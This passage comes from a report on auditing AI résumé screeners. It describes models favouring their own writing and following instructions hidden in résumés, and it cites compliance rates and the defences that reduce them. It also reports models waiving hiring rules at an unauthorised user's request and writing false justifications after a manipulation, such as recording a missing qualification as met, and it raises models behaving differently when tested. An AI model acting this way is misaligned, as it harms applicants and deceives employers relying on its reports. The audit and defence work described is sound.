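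After adjusting for measures of writing quality, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's figure was 82 points, equivalent to picking its own version about 91 times in 100. Measures such as sentence length and tone can't fully capture quality, so the researchers also asked 18 people to judge samples of the pairs. The models consistently chose their own summaries even when people preferred the human ones.

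Whether the models were recognising their own work is less clear. When choosing between two models' summaries, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B had little preference. Any text in a chatbot's style may therefore get some of the advantage. Forcing the models to choose may also have exaggerated a slight preference.

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting by giving the screening model pools of five human summaries and five of its own, describing the same five people, and asking it to choose four finalists. The model's own summaries were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. All these models date from around 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

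Two remedies helped. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the preference from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to between 23 and 30 points for all three models tested. The small models then have most of the votes and may judge résumés poorly, so an employer would have to check that the panel still picks good candidates.

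Selection rates would barely reflect this failure, even if one group used the favoured chatbot much more than another. Suppose a model selects 30 per cent of the résumés it wrote and 20 per cent of the rest, and 60 per cent of younger applicants and 40 per cent of older ones used it to write theirs. It then selects 26 per cent of younger applicants and 24 per cent of older ones, a ratio of 0.92. An experiment that swaps only names would also miss the preference, because both versions have the same author. A validity study might find that polished résumés scored too high, but not if it relied on applications from before chatbots became popular. The most direct test is a paired-résumé experiment that changes the author instead of the name, as Xu and colleagues did.

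### Instructions hidden in applications

Some applicants add text to their résumés that is meant for the screening software and that a human reader is unlikely to notice, such as an instruction to recommend them. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It works because a language model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé as the same kind of input. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) cites a measurement that found such text in roughly 1 per cent of résumés in a working screening system. At that rate, an employer choosing 100 of 1,000 applicants to interview could give a tenth of the places to applicants who manipulated the system, if all ten succeeded.

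Roy and colleagues tested four recent open-weight models. Without safeguards, three of them frequently followed instructions placed in a résumé, in up to about 96 per cent of cases. Warning the model to treat a résumé as evidence, not instructions, and clearly marking the applicant's text could reduce this to below 6 per cent. But Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed embedded instructions under one of the stronger safeguards.

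The same weakness lets a company's staff bypass its hiring rules. When a user asked the models to waive a mandatory requirement and shortlist someone, without the authority to make that exception, the models complied 65 per cent of the time. Stating who could authorise exceptions reduced this to 6 per cent, and marking the user's request as separate from the employer's rules reduced it to about 1 per cent.

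A manager who reads the model's explanation may not learn that a manipulation changed the decision. Roy and colleagues found new faults in the justification in all 93 cases where an attempted manipulation reversed the decision. For example, the model might record a missing qualification as met. When the decision stayed the same, such faults appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases.

If applicants from every group hide instructions in their résumés equally often, the ratio of selection rates will not change. Tests with paired résumés also miss the problem, because both copies contain the same hidden text and both succeed. A validity study would detect it only if enough manipulators got jobs and did badly in them. An employer needs a security test instead, in which someone plants harmless instructions and checks whether any decision changes. Software can also filter applications before the model reads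 them. Barach's filter caught 94 per cent of planted instructions with no false alarms, but the résumés were synthetic and he had built them for the test.

### Traits and combinations that the tests leave out

A model may also favour applicants for features that discrimination law doesn't cover. *Biases in the Blind Spot* used an automated method and found one such preference in hiring, where QwQ-32B favoured applicants who knew Spanish. In the other decisions it examined, loans and university admissions, it found that models responded to the formality of an applicant's writing and to proficiency in English without giving these as reasons.

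Whether this is a failure depends on the job, since formal writing may be useful to a paralegal but irrelevant to a welder. The researchers use "bias" only to mean a systematic effect on decisions, and leave whoever audits the model to judge whether that effect is fair. The law settles that question for race and sex, but for an unprotected trait the employer has to decide whether the trait should count, preferably before seeing the results.

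A comparison of selection rates will reveal such a preference only if the trait is much more common in one protected group. Language ability can be closely tied to national origin, so a preference for fluent English may produce a disparity that a court would examine, but a preference for a certain résumé template probably won't. A validity study could show that people who used the template scored high but performed no better than anyone else, if the study recorded which template each person used.

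Discrimination against combinations of traits is also hard to detect, because the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable as traits are added. New York City's audits cover race and sex together but not age, although the widest differences that Bone and colleagues found involved all three. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and most of the resulting groups would include too few real applicants to yield a meaningful ratio. A researcher with synthetic résumés can make every group large enough, but would still have to correct for more than a thousand significance tests and would miss any feature that nobody had listed.

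### The case for using the legal tests

The legal tests have some advantages over other ways of evaluating alignment. They measure what a model does and don't depend on its explanations, which matters because the experiments on realistic screening showed that models leave race and sex out of their stated reasons even when these affect the decision. A test on real applicants also avoids the artificial situation of a laboratory experiment, which a model might recognise.

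Legal tests also set the standard in advance. An evaluator who can choose the measure after seeing the data can usually find one that makes a model look good or bad. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, named their main comparison before collecting any data, so they had to report that the predicted effect did not appear. The four-fifths rule is crude, and developers can optimise for it, but it is publicly known. Legislatures and courts likewise set the list of protected traits, whereas a researcher who decides which features of an applicant are "irrelevant" makes a value judgement that nobody else has approved.

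Outsiders can run some of these tests without permission. A journalist, for example, can pay for access to a model and send it paired résumés. But Bommasani and colleagues could study shared errors only because a vendor agreed to share its records under a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement ended their access in December 2025, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing records.

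The most persuasive argument is that paired inputs can test the effect of any feature, protected or not. The experiments on layout, order, authorship and Spanish all follow the design of Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with names. Researchers can also check how sensitive such a test is by planting a bias of known size. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 in their medical triage rankings, their analysis recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, it recovered 0.08 but could not distinguish that result from zero. After a check like this, an auditor who reports no bias can also say how large a bias the test would have missed.

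This strongly supports the paired experiment, but it supports the ratio of selection rates much less. Even a perfect set of paired experiments can only show that a model ignores what it should ignore, so a program that rejects everybody would pass them all. In Chen and Xiao's study, a simple keyword-matching program changed its answer in only 4 per cent of comparisons, far less often than any language model, yet it ranked the stronger candidate higher only 49 per cent of the time. Roy and colleagues similarly found that MiniMax-M3 shortlisted a software engineer in every run, even after they removed three required qualifications from the résumé.

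The test by Castleman and colleagues fills this gap because it changes candidates' qualifications, which should affect the decision. It also doesn't require the vendor's cooperation. Together, the two kinds of paired test cover much more of what an employer wants from a screener than selection rates do, but neither shows who will be good at the job or who is being rejected everywhere else.

The table shows whether the three legal tests, as people usually run them, detect each failure, and names a test that would reveal it. The last two rows cover failures described with the experiments on realistic screening.

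| Failure | Ratio of selection rates | Paired résumés with names changed | Validity study | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary decisions | No | Only if the auditor reports the flip rate | Partly, as a weaker correlation | Repeat runs and change the wording, layout and order |
| Errors shared across employers | No | No | No | Run the same applications through several employers' systems |
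| Preference for the model's own writing | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Change the author of the text |
| Hidden instructions | No | No | Rarely | Plant harmless instructions |
| Preference for an unprotected trait | Only if it is much more common in one group | No | Only if someone records the trait | Change that trait alone |
| Bias against a combination of traits | Only if the auditor splits the groups and they are large enough | Only if the names signal the whole combination | Rarely | Change several traits together |
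| Undisclosed reasons | No | Yes, if the auditor also reads the explanations | No | Compare the explanations in discordant pairs |
| Different behaviour under test | Avoids the problem by using real decisions | Only if the test is disguised | Avoids the problem if the scores come from ordinary use | Run the same pairs openly and in disguise |
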